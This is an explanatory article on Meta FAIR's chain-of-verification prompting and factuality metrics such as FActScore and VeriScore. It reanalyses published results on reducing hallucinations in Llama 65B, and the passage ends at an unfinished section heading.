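# Chain-of-verification prompting and factuality training at Meta FAIR

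## Factual errors in model answers and how they are counted

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. These models answer questions fluently, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement of fact a hallucination.

Since 2023, researchers at FAIR, Meta's artificial-intelligence laboratory, have tried to reduce hallucinations in two ways. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts to make a model question and revise its own draft, without changing the model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses training that rewards answers whose statements hold up when checked. Both approaches need a way to count the errors in an answer, and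 how they are counted affects which methods look successful.

### Why models state falsehoods

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model towards the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

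Factual errors first arise in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model had learned in pretraining that a date belongs in that position, but it could not infer the correct date from patterns in language.

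Their mathematical argument turns this into a lower bound. It uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take the test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate on this test, minus two terms that are usually small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a birthday cannot classify it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The bound does not cover a model that always answers "I don't know", since such a model has failed at predicting text. *Evaluating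 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, contrasts one-off details with regularities such as grammar, which recur so often that they do not create the same pressure toward errors.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people to check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia. The share of statements supported by Wikipedia fell from 80% for the most familiar subjects to 16% for the rarest.

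Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. Preference training can add to the problem, because the people who compare answers often favour confident ones over hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training and reinforcement learning reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

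Errors in long answers can also lead to further errors, because the model builds each sentence on the ones before it, including the wrong ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No", often wrongly, and then wrote a justification to match. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked about their own false claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. The models could often recognize errors in a separate session that they had missed while justifying an answer, and chain-of-verification relies on this difference.

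Those models date from early 2023, and yes-or-no puzzles are very different from biographies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined long factual answers from eleven newer open models and found that errors generally became more frequent towards the end. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely.

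Min and colleagues also found more errors late in an answer, but they offered two explanations. Early errors may lead to later ones, or biographies may open with the facts that training text repeats most, such as nationality and profession. Chakrabarti partly separates these explanations by looking only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which avoids comparing easy topics with hard ones. A run of obscure details within a single answer could still account for some of the effect.

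### Short answers, lists and long-form answers

Errors are easier to catch in some kinds of answers than in others. The question "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" calls for a short answer, which a grader can compare with a stored one (Johannes Gutenberg, 1450) and mark as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Scoring is a little looser for list questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Wikidata, a public database, lists around 600 correct names for a typical question of this kind, but a model gives only a handful. The researchers did not expect a full list, so they counted how many of the model's names were right and how many were wrong.

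A long-form answer, such as a biography or an explanation of several paragraphs, cannot be checked against a single stored answer, because many different biographies of the same person can be good. Marking the whole text true or false does not make sense either. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Human checkers can judge each piece, at a cost of about $4 for a text of 110 to 150 words. Asking another language model whether the whole answer is true is unreliable because, as Chen and colleagues note, that model hallucinates too.

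### The automatic check

The standard solution is to have a language model split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, the invented sentence "Ines Halvorsen, a Norwegian geologist, mapped the Storfonn glacier in 1911" contains four: Halvorsen was Norwegian, she was a geologist, she mapped the glacier, and she did so in 1911. A search then collects evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or the web, and a language model marks the claim as supported or not by that evidence. If the evidence gives the year as 1913, the last claim fails and the other three still count as supported.

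The check shows whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Min and colleagues chose this approach because sources disagree and readers should be able to choose which one to trust. It also means that a true statement counts as an error if the source doesn't mention it.

The judging model also makes mistakes. The best automatic versions that Min and colleagues built came within two percentage points of the human score for each of three systems when averaged over many biographies, but individual verdicts were less reliable. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Such errors matter more when researchers use the check to pick the better of two answers during training than when they average its results over hundreds of texts.

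### Precision, recall and detail level

Suppose a model writes a biography that contains 20 claims, and the evidence supports 14 of them. Three numbers describe the result.

Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 14/20, or 0.70. The detail level is the number of supported claims, here 14. Recall is meant to measure how much of the content that belongs in the answer is actually there. Nobody has a complete list of what a biography ought to contain, so researchers set a target number of supported claims, K, and define recall as the detail level divided by K, capped at 1. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that kind of question. For biographies this was 26, which gives a recall of 14/26, or 0.54. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision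 + recall), or 0.61 here.

If the model drops 10 of its claims, 5 false and 5 true, 9 of the remaining 10 are supported.

| | Claims | Detail level | Precision | Recall (K = 26) | F1 (K = 26) | F1 (K = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Trimmed answer | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Precision rises from 0.70 to 0.90 because the answer makes fewer claims, but the model has learned nothing new and the reader loses five correct facts. An answer with a single correct claim would have a precision of 1. Chen and colleagues found that training with a reward for precision alone pushed their model towards shorter, less detailed answers.

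The trimmed answer has a lower F1 score when K is 26 but a higher one when K is 11, the value used in the last column, which Song and colleagues computed for a set of everyday chatbot conversations. Whether the trimmed answer is better depends on the reader. Someone who cannot check anything may well prefer nine good claims out of ten, while a student who wants a full account may not. A gain in precision therefore means little unless we also know how the detail level changed.

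### FActScore and VeriScore

Min and colleagues built FActScore to check biographies against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, averaged over the prompts that the model answers, so a model can raise it by making fewer, safer claims or by declining hard questions. The researchers acknowledged both weaknesses and advised others to report the number of claims and the refusal rate with the score. In their results, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and refused less often.

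FActScore also gives every claim the same weight, one of the assumptions that *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists. A wrong profession lowers the score as much as a wrong date for a minor award, and leaving out something essential doesn't lower it at all. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

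VeriScore, the measure that Song and colleagues proposed, changes the first step of the check. FActScore splits the whole text into claims, which works for biographies because they consist almost entirely of facts. Other answers contain advice, opinions and comparisons; one text in their study likened a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. No source can support such a comparison, so FActScore would count it as an error. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, describes as claims about a single event or state with enough detail to check against reliable external sources. VeriScore also uses the neighbouring sentences to replace the pronoun in a phrase like "his film" with the person's name. It then searches Google for each claim, gives the judging model up to ten results, and reports F1 instead of precision alone.

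Three human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those from SAFE, an earlier web-based check that reused most of FActScore's method for splitting text. They preferred VeriScore's lists about 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are merely inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because no result mentioned one part of the claim or the link between its parts. One claim that VeriScore counted as unsupported was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. After a long search, the researchers could find nothing for or against it. A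 "hallucination rate" based on VeriScore therefore includes many statements that nobody has shown to be false, so it is safer to read it as a comparison between models than as a literal error rate.

Two further limits affect the training work. The original VeriScore takes minutes per answer, so Chen and colleagues wrote a much faster version for training. Neither measure accounts for whether a supported claim is relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap.

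### Accuracy and honesty

All these measures compare an answer with a source, not with what the model "believes". They therefore measure accuracy, which is whether a statement matches the facts, and not honesty, which is whether a speaker says what they believe. The two can differ because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a liar can say something true by accident.

It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) offers a workable substitute: a model is uncertain about an answer to the extent that it would give a conflicting one if asked again, and its wording should reflect that uncertainty. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 failed on honesty as well as accuracy when it gave three different birthdays without hedging. If it had given the same wrong date every time, Yona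 and colleagues would call the error an "honest mistake", which only better knowledge can fix. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, while the Meta researchers use it for any plausible falsehood.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. This can be true even if declining also withholds many correct answers, as Yona and colleagues argue. In their simulation, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%, because its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones sharply enough.

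Meta's methods chiefly target accuracy. FActScore and VeriScore give a lucky guess the same credit as a fact the model would repeat every time. Training on these scores may lead a model to leave out claims it is unsure of, which would look like honesty, but the scores do not require it. Chain-of-verification comes closer to measuring honesty because it compares a draft with the answers the same model gives when asked each question separately, which tests whether its answers are consistent. Even there, Dhuliawala and colleagues judged the outcome by how many of the final statements were correct.

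## How chain-of-verification works

Dhuliawala and colleagues released chain-of-verification (CoVe) in September 2023 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2024. The method assumes that a model, given suitable prompts, can plan and carry out a check of its own work, then use the results to write a better answer.

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 65B, an open Meta model that had been pretrained but not trained further. Such a model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so each prompt opens with a few worked examples of the task, typically three, and the model follows their pattern. The researchers expected that a plain instruction could replace the examples for a model that follows instructions well, at least when planning the check.

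### The four steps

The paper's running example is the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", which ChatGPT had answered badly.

**Draft.** The first prompt contains only the request, and the model answers as it normally would. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and several others. The experiments use this draft as the baseline for the final answer.

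The second prompt contains the request and the draft, and the model writes questions that could expose a mistake, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and "Where was Donald Trump born?", for each person on the list. The model can word the questions in any way.

The model then answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg. All three are correct, even though the draft had listed Clinton and Bloomberg as born in New York.

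In the revision step, the model receives the request, the draft, and the questions with their answers, and writes the final list. It removes Clinton and Bloomberg and keeps Trump. The next name is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was presumably further down the draft, since the published example truncates both lists.

The model has to detect the mismatch between Chicago and New York while it writes the final list, because no separate program compares the birthplaces with the request. Nothing checks the list afterwards, so a name that first appears there reaches the reader unverified.

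Dhuliawala and colleagues split each biography into passages, such as single sentences, because a long draft and the worked examples together took up too much of Llama 65B's context window. For each passage, the model writes out every fact it finds, followed by a question about that fact. A sentence dating the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848 might lead to the question "When did the Mexican American war start and end?" In the revision step, the prompt contains the original passage, then the words "From another source", then the questions and answers, which actually come from the same model. The model then rewrites the passage to keep what it has in common with the questions and answers.

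### What the model can see while it answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the method, which differ mainly in how much text the prompt contains when the model answers a verification question.

In the joint version, a single prompt covers both the questions and the answers. The model writes each question and answers it immediately, with the request and the draft still in its context. This makes it more likely to repeat claims from the draft. Because the draft lists Michael Bloomberg among people born in New York, for example, the model is more likely to answer "New York" to "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?"

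In the two-step version, the model answers all the verification questions in a separate prompt that does not include the draft, so it cannot copy from the draft directly. It can still see the other questions and its earlier answers, and a mistake in one answer could affect the next.

The factored version removes that influence too. A short program splits the list of questions and puts each one in a separate prompt with only the worked examples. Dhuliawala and colleagues took the name "factored" from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who had models break a problem into smaller questions and answer each in a fresh context. Radhakrishnan's team noticed a weakness that also applies to CoVe. Models sometimes write questions that make no sense on their own, such as "When did she take office?" in a prompt that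 doesn't mention who she is.

The fourth version, factor+revise, answers the questions in the same way, then adds a comparison step. For each question, the model uses another prompt to compare the original fact with the new answer and labels the fact CONSISTENT, INCONSISTENT or PARTIALLY CONSISTENT. It also writes out any part of the fact that is consistent with the new answer. The model then uses these labels to write the final answer, so it no longer has to spot every mismatch while writing.

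This comparison is reliable only if the verification question matches the claim being checked. In one example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft places the Mexican–American War after the 1845 annexation of Texas by the United States. The verification question is "When did Texas secede from Mexico?", and the answer is 1836. They write that the comparison should detect an inconsistency here, but both dates are right. Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. Because the question is about a different event, acting on the label would delete a true statement.

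Zhang and colleagues' results from new sessions fit this account. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a new session it correctly answered that he had gone to Bowdoin.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt offered advice, supposedly from another model, and let Gemma change its answer. In half of the conditions, this prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was neutral, Gemma never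 changed it.

Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because Gemma sampled its words partly at random and would sometimes have answered differently anyway. Kumaran and colleagues also counted changes here whether or not they improved the answer. Their experiment supports the claim that seeing its earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it, but hiding that answer does not by itself make the next one correct.

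The model needs to see the draft in order to revise it. The phrase "From another source" may help here, although Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test the wording. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error was in their own reply. CoVe's revision prompt presents the draft as material to work on, which is closer to the user-message condition, where models did better.

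However, Tsui planted those errors, and some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves in mathematics and factual answers, even when the text appeared to come from the user. Presenting the draft as someone else's work therefore probably does little to correct real errors, and most of the correction has to come from answers that the model wrote without seeing the draft.

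### The 17% and 70% figures

CoVe can work only if a model answers short verification questions more accurately than it writes the full answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this on list questions they built from Wikidata, such as one asking for politicians born in Boston. About 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the verification questions about individual names.

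The sample was small, with 56 list questions and an average of about 3.5 names per draft, or roughly 200 names in total, of which about 33 were right. Even so, the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Llama 65B had learned the birthplaces of many people it wrongly listed, so missing knowledge cannot explain all the errors in its drafts.

The two percentages measure different abilities, though. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to recall people given a city, whereas a verification question names a person and asks for the city. The verification question is probably easier because an article about a politician usually gives their birthplace, and few texts list politicians by birthplace. The 70% figure therefore does not mean that Llama 65B could have written a list that was 70% correct.

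In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. They treat CoVe as an exception because a list of names splits into parts that are much easier to check than to produce, and they add that many real tasks lack this property.

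A biography splits into separate facts, as a list does, but checking each fact is no easier than writing it. To answer "When was she born?", the model must supply the same date it needed to write about her birth. Any benefit must therefore come from asking the question in isolation. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured gains on biographies, but the comparison of 17% with 70% comes from lists, so it cannot explain those gains.

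An accuracy of 70% on the verification questions is also a poor guide to how good the final list will be. Suppose a model drafts 100 names, 17 right and 83 wrong, and gives the correct birthplace for 70% of the people in each group. It keeps about 12 of the 17 right names and drops the other 5 because it gets their birthplaces wrong. It drops about 58 of the wrong names because it correctly answers that those people were born elsewhere.

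It is harder to predict what happens to the remaining 25 wrong names, since the model gives each of them a false birthplace. If that birthplace is always the city in the request, all 25 stay, and the final list has 12 right names out of 37, a precision of 32%. If it is always some other city, all 25 are removed, though for the wrong reason, and only the 12 right names remain. The same 70% is therefore compatible with a final precision anywhere between 32% and 100%.

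Dhuliawala and colleagues measured a precision of 0.32 for the factored version on this test, at the bottom of that range. This may be because the model's errors are linked. If it has learned a false connection between a person and Boston, it may list that person as a Bostonian and also give Boston as their birthplace when asked, even with the draft hidden. The revision step may also have kept some names that failed their check, so the calculation does not identify the cause.

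A single accuracy figure also hides how often the check rejects right answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports both the share of wrong answers a model flags and the share of right answers it leaves alone. Over repeated rounds of checking and correcting, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but left fewer of the right ones alone. When each round used a single checking call, correction turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. CoVe runs only one round, so it is less exposed to this decline. But Dhuliawala and colleagues do not split their 70% figure into right and wrong names, so readers cannot tell from it which kind of mistake the checks made.

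### Open questions and yes/no questions

The wording of the verification questions also affects the result. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on Wiki-Category, a harder set of 55 list questions made from the names of Wikipedia categories, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films". They compared questions from a fixed template, "Does X answer the question", where X is a drafted item; yes/no questions that the model wrote, which include the drafted fact; and open questions that the model wrote, which ask for the fact without supplying it. The table gives the precision of the final lists; the drafts had a precision of 0.12.

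| Verification questions | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Under factored answering, each change in the questions brought an improvement of 0.03, but under joint answering, open questions did no better than yes/no questions. This fits the explanation about the draft. An open question is useful because it leaves out the claim under test, but in the joint version the claim is still visible in the draft. A yes/no question undoes some of the benefit of factoring because it repeats the draft's claim in the separate prompt.

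The differences are small. With 55 test questions and a few names per answer, a handful of names could account for the gap between 0.19 and 0.22. Dhuliawala and colleagues give no margins of error. They expected question type to matter more for long answers, whose more varied facts fit a fixed template poorly, but they did not run that comparison.

The paper's appendix includes ChatGPT conversations that show how a yes/no question can mislead the model. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also answered Washington when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, but agreed when asked whether he was born in Boston. It then contradicted itself in the same reply by naming the hospital as Georgetown University Hospital in Washington.

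Models do not always agree in this way. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes/no questions in new sessions, it still rejected most of its own false claims, including the one about Hale. But they checked only claims that the model had got wrong, so "no" was always the right answer. A model that leans towards "no" would do well on this test but would also reject many true facts if CoVe used it to check a draft. Open questions avoid both problems because they give the model no suggestion to accept or reject.

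### The cost in prompts

An ordinary answer takes one prompt, but the number CoVe uses depends on the version. The table below assumes a draft with ten claims and one question per claim.

| Version | Draft | Questions | Answers | Comparisons | Revision | Total | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | 1, shared with answers | – | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-step | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 | 4 |
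| Factored | 1 | 1 | 10 | – | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| Factor+revise | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 23 | 5 |

The number of prompts in the joint and two-step versions doesn't depend on how many claims the draft contains. The factored version adds one prompt per claim, and factor+revise adds two.

The time a user waits grows much more slowly than the number of prompts. In the factored version, the ten answers do not depend on one another, so a server can produce them all at once. The ten comparisons in factor+revise can also run in parallel, since each needs only one fact and one answer. The draft, questions, answers and revision must still be produced in that order. With enough computing capacity, the factored version therefore takes about as many rounds as the two-step version, despite using more than three times as many prompts.

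Biographies take more prompts, because Dhuliawala and colleagues planned questions and revised the text passage by passage. If the ten claims are spread over three sentences, the factored version needs three planning prompts and three revision prompts, which raises its total from 13 to 17. Each prompt also includes its worked examples, and these repeated examples make up much of the text the model processes.

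Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a user who sees the verification questions and answers can understand why the model changed its draft.

Kamoi and colleagues argue that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use a similar amount of computing, such as generating several answers and taking a majority vote. On the Wikidata questions, that could mean using the 13 prompts to draft 13 lists and keeping the names that recur. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared CoVe only with single answers, with or without a prompt to think step by step. Their results can show that checking improves on a single draft, but not that it works better than asking the model more often.

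### The model's own knowledge as a ceiling

Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that CoVe reduces hallucinations without eliminating them, and that the model's abilities limit how much it can improve. If a model has wrongly learned that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will probably include him in the draft, give New York as his birthplace when asked separately, and keep him in the final list. Hiding the draft does not help, because the error comes from the model's training, not the draft. The reader then gets a false statement that seems to have been verified.

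*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe without outside data can also confirm wrong answers in engineering, where the relevant information is detailed and often changes. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already suggested letting the model consult a search engine or a document collection in the third step instead of relying on its more error-prone memory, but they left that for later work.

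"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tests CoVe only on factual errors that an answer states directly, not on mistakes in reasoning or on opinions. An essay could give the right years for the annexation of Texas and the war that followed, then draw a false conclusion about why the war broke out. If the verification questions ask only for the dates, every answer will match the draft and the false conclusion will stay in the text.

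## What chain-of-verification gained in Meta's tests

In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether CoVe reduces false content without also reducing correct content. It reduced false content on all four tests, but the model lost a third of its right answers on one test and gained some on another.

All the CoVe runs used Llama 65B without instruction tuning, prompted with a few worked examples of each task. The model always chose the most probable next word, so it gave the same answer every time to a given prompt. The baseline is its draft before verification.

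### The four tests and the main scores

The Wikidata test has 56 questions like the one about Boston politicians, with the profession and city varied. For the 55 Wiki-Category questions, the researchers left out categories that combine several conditions.

MultiSpanQA is a reading test whose questions have several separate answers, such as the inventor and date of the printing press. The researchers removed the passages, so the model had to answer from memory. They kept 418 questions about simple facts with very short answers. Llama 65B was more likely to know these answers, so the results may not hold for harder questions.

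For the biographies, the researchers used Min and colleagues' prompt, "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and scored the answers with an automatic version of FActScore. They did not say how many people they asked about, but they probably used the same set of 183 people as the scores they copied for commercial systems.

| Version | Wikidata (precision) | Wiki-Category (precision) | MultiSpanQA (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
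|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Every version of CoVe beat the draft on every test where the researchers tried it. The table has gaps because they ran the two-step version only on lists and factor+revise only on biographies, so the largest gain on long answers comes from a single test. The researchers don't mention using separate questions to develop the prompts. If they adjusted the prompts while looking at these test questions, the scores would be somewhat inflated.

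### Wikidata lists: fewer wrong names and fewer right ones

Dhuliawala and colleagues report the average number of right and wrong names per question. Multiplying by 56 gives the totals.

| Version | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 33 | 165 | 0.17 |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | 21 | 38 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 0.32 |

The two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, a drop of 77%, and right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a drop of 36%. The researchers call the loss of right names "relatively small". That is fair in absolute terms, since the model lost 12 right names and 127 wrong ones, but it had few right names to begin with and lost more than a third of them.

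The drafts contained five wrong names for every right one, so deleting names at random would have removed them in about that ratio. The two-step version removed between ten and eleven wrong names for each right name it lost, so its checks were about twice as selective as chance.

The final lists are better for a reader who has to look up every name, because they contain 127 fewer wrong names. They are of little use to someone who wants to know which politicians were born in Boston, but so were the drafts. The average answer shrank from 3.5 names to about one. Only 21 correct names remained across 56 questions, so at least 35 of the final lists contained no correct name, as did at least 23 of the drafts.

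The ranking of the versions is based on little data. The two-step and factored versions kept the same number of right names and differ by only six wrong ones, so a few different answers could have reversed their order. The improvement over the draft is more secure. If we treat each name as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 0.12 to 0.22 for the draft and 0.24 to 0.48 for the two-step version. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because names in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

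### Inconsistent figures for Wiki-Category

On both list tests, precision is total correct names divided by total names, so readers can recompute it from the averages. The recomputed values all match the published ones for the Wikidata test, but they differ in two Wiki-Category rows of the September 2023 preprint.

| Version | Right names per question | Wrong names per question | Published precision | Precision from the counts |
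|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Factored | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The two-step row has the larger error. It lists 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong names per question, so about half of the names are right, but the published precision is 0.21. A precision of 0.21 would require about 1.88 wrong names per question. The factored row is off by less, but still by more than rounding can explain.

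It is unclear which numbers are wrong. The factored precision of 0.22 also appears in the paper's comparison of question types, which is weak evidence that the published precision figures are correct. However, the researchers may have copied the number from one table to the other.

Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the two-step version did best on Wikidata and the factored version did best on Wiki-Category. If the counts are right, however, the two-step version did best on both, and by a wide margin on Wiki-Category. If the precision figures are right, the two versions nearly tied on Wiki-Category, at 0.21 and 0.22. Either way, the list tests give no good evidence that a separate prompt for each question works better than one separate prompt for all of them, even though it uses many more prompts.

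Both readings support hiding the draft from the model while it answers the verification questions. The joint version, in which the draft stays visible, had the lowest precision of the three CoVe versions on both tests. It also lost 45% of the correct names on Wiki-Category, while the two-step and factored versions lost less than 10%, if their counts are right.

### MultiSpanQA: more correct answers

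F1 on MultiSpanQA rose from 0.39 for the draft to 0.46 for the joint version and 0.48 for the factored version. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 in both versions. Recall, the share of expected answers that the model gave, rose from 0.38 to 0.42 in the joint version and 0.46 in the factored version.

The rise in recall means the model added correct answers that were missing from its drafts, since deleting wrong answers can't increase recall. The kind of verification question probably explains why this happened here and not on the Wikidata lists. The answer to "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" can show that her name doesn't belong on a list, but it can't supply a better name. If a draft gives the wrong year for the printing press, though, asking "When did Gutenberg invent the printing press?" may return the right year, which the model can put in its final answer.

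This is the clearest case in which CoVe corrected answers instead of only removing them. The test is also much larger than either list test, with 418 questions. But the gap between 0.46 and 0.48 is small enough to be due to chance, and Dhuliawala and colleagues report no margins of error.

### Biographies: how many facts survived

On biographies, factor+revise raised FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the number of claims by the score gives only a rough count of the claims supported by Wikipedia, because FActScore averages the precision of each biography, and precision may vary with length.

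| Version | Claims | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 12.3 | 71.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

On the biographies, factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported claims and only about 5% of the supported ones. This tradeoff was much better than on the Wikidata lists, and much better than with the joint and factored versions, which removed about 16% and 20% of the supported claims.

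The factored version scored higher than the joint version because it removed more unsupported claims, though it also kept slightly fewer supported ones. Factor+revise removed more unsupported claims than the factored version and kept more supported ones. Half of its total gain of 15.5 points came from the added comparison step, perhaps because the model no longer had to look for mismatches while it rewrote the passage. The study made this comparison on only one task, so it is hard to know how general the benefit is.

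The true gain in precision may be larger than the published one, depending on a setting in the scoring software. By default, the FActScore program lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not say whether they left this penalty on. The CoVe biographies averaged about 12 claims, so many probably had fewer than ten. If the penalty was on, it would have lowered the CoVe scores more than the baseline's.

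### The automatic judge

The researchers rated the biographies with the version of the automatic check that Min and colleagues call LLAMA+NP, not with human raters. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether they support each claim. It then hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the text of Wikipedia. A claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

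Min and colleagues compared this judge with human raters on three systems. It came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and within 0.4 points for ChatGPT. For PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, the judge gave 61.6 and the human raters gave 71.5. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on which system wrote the text, and neither team compared it with human ratings of Llama 65B's biographies.

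An error of this size would not eliminate the gain from 55.9 to 71.4. The draft and the revised biography also come from the same model and probably share a style, so some of the judge's bias should cancel out. Smaller differences, such as the 2.9 points between the joint and factored versions, are much less certain.

Human ratings of the 183 drafts and 183 factor+revise answers would have cost only about $1,500 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

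### Llama 2 Chat and the case against instruction tuning

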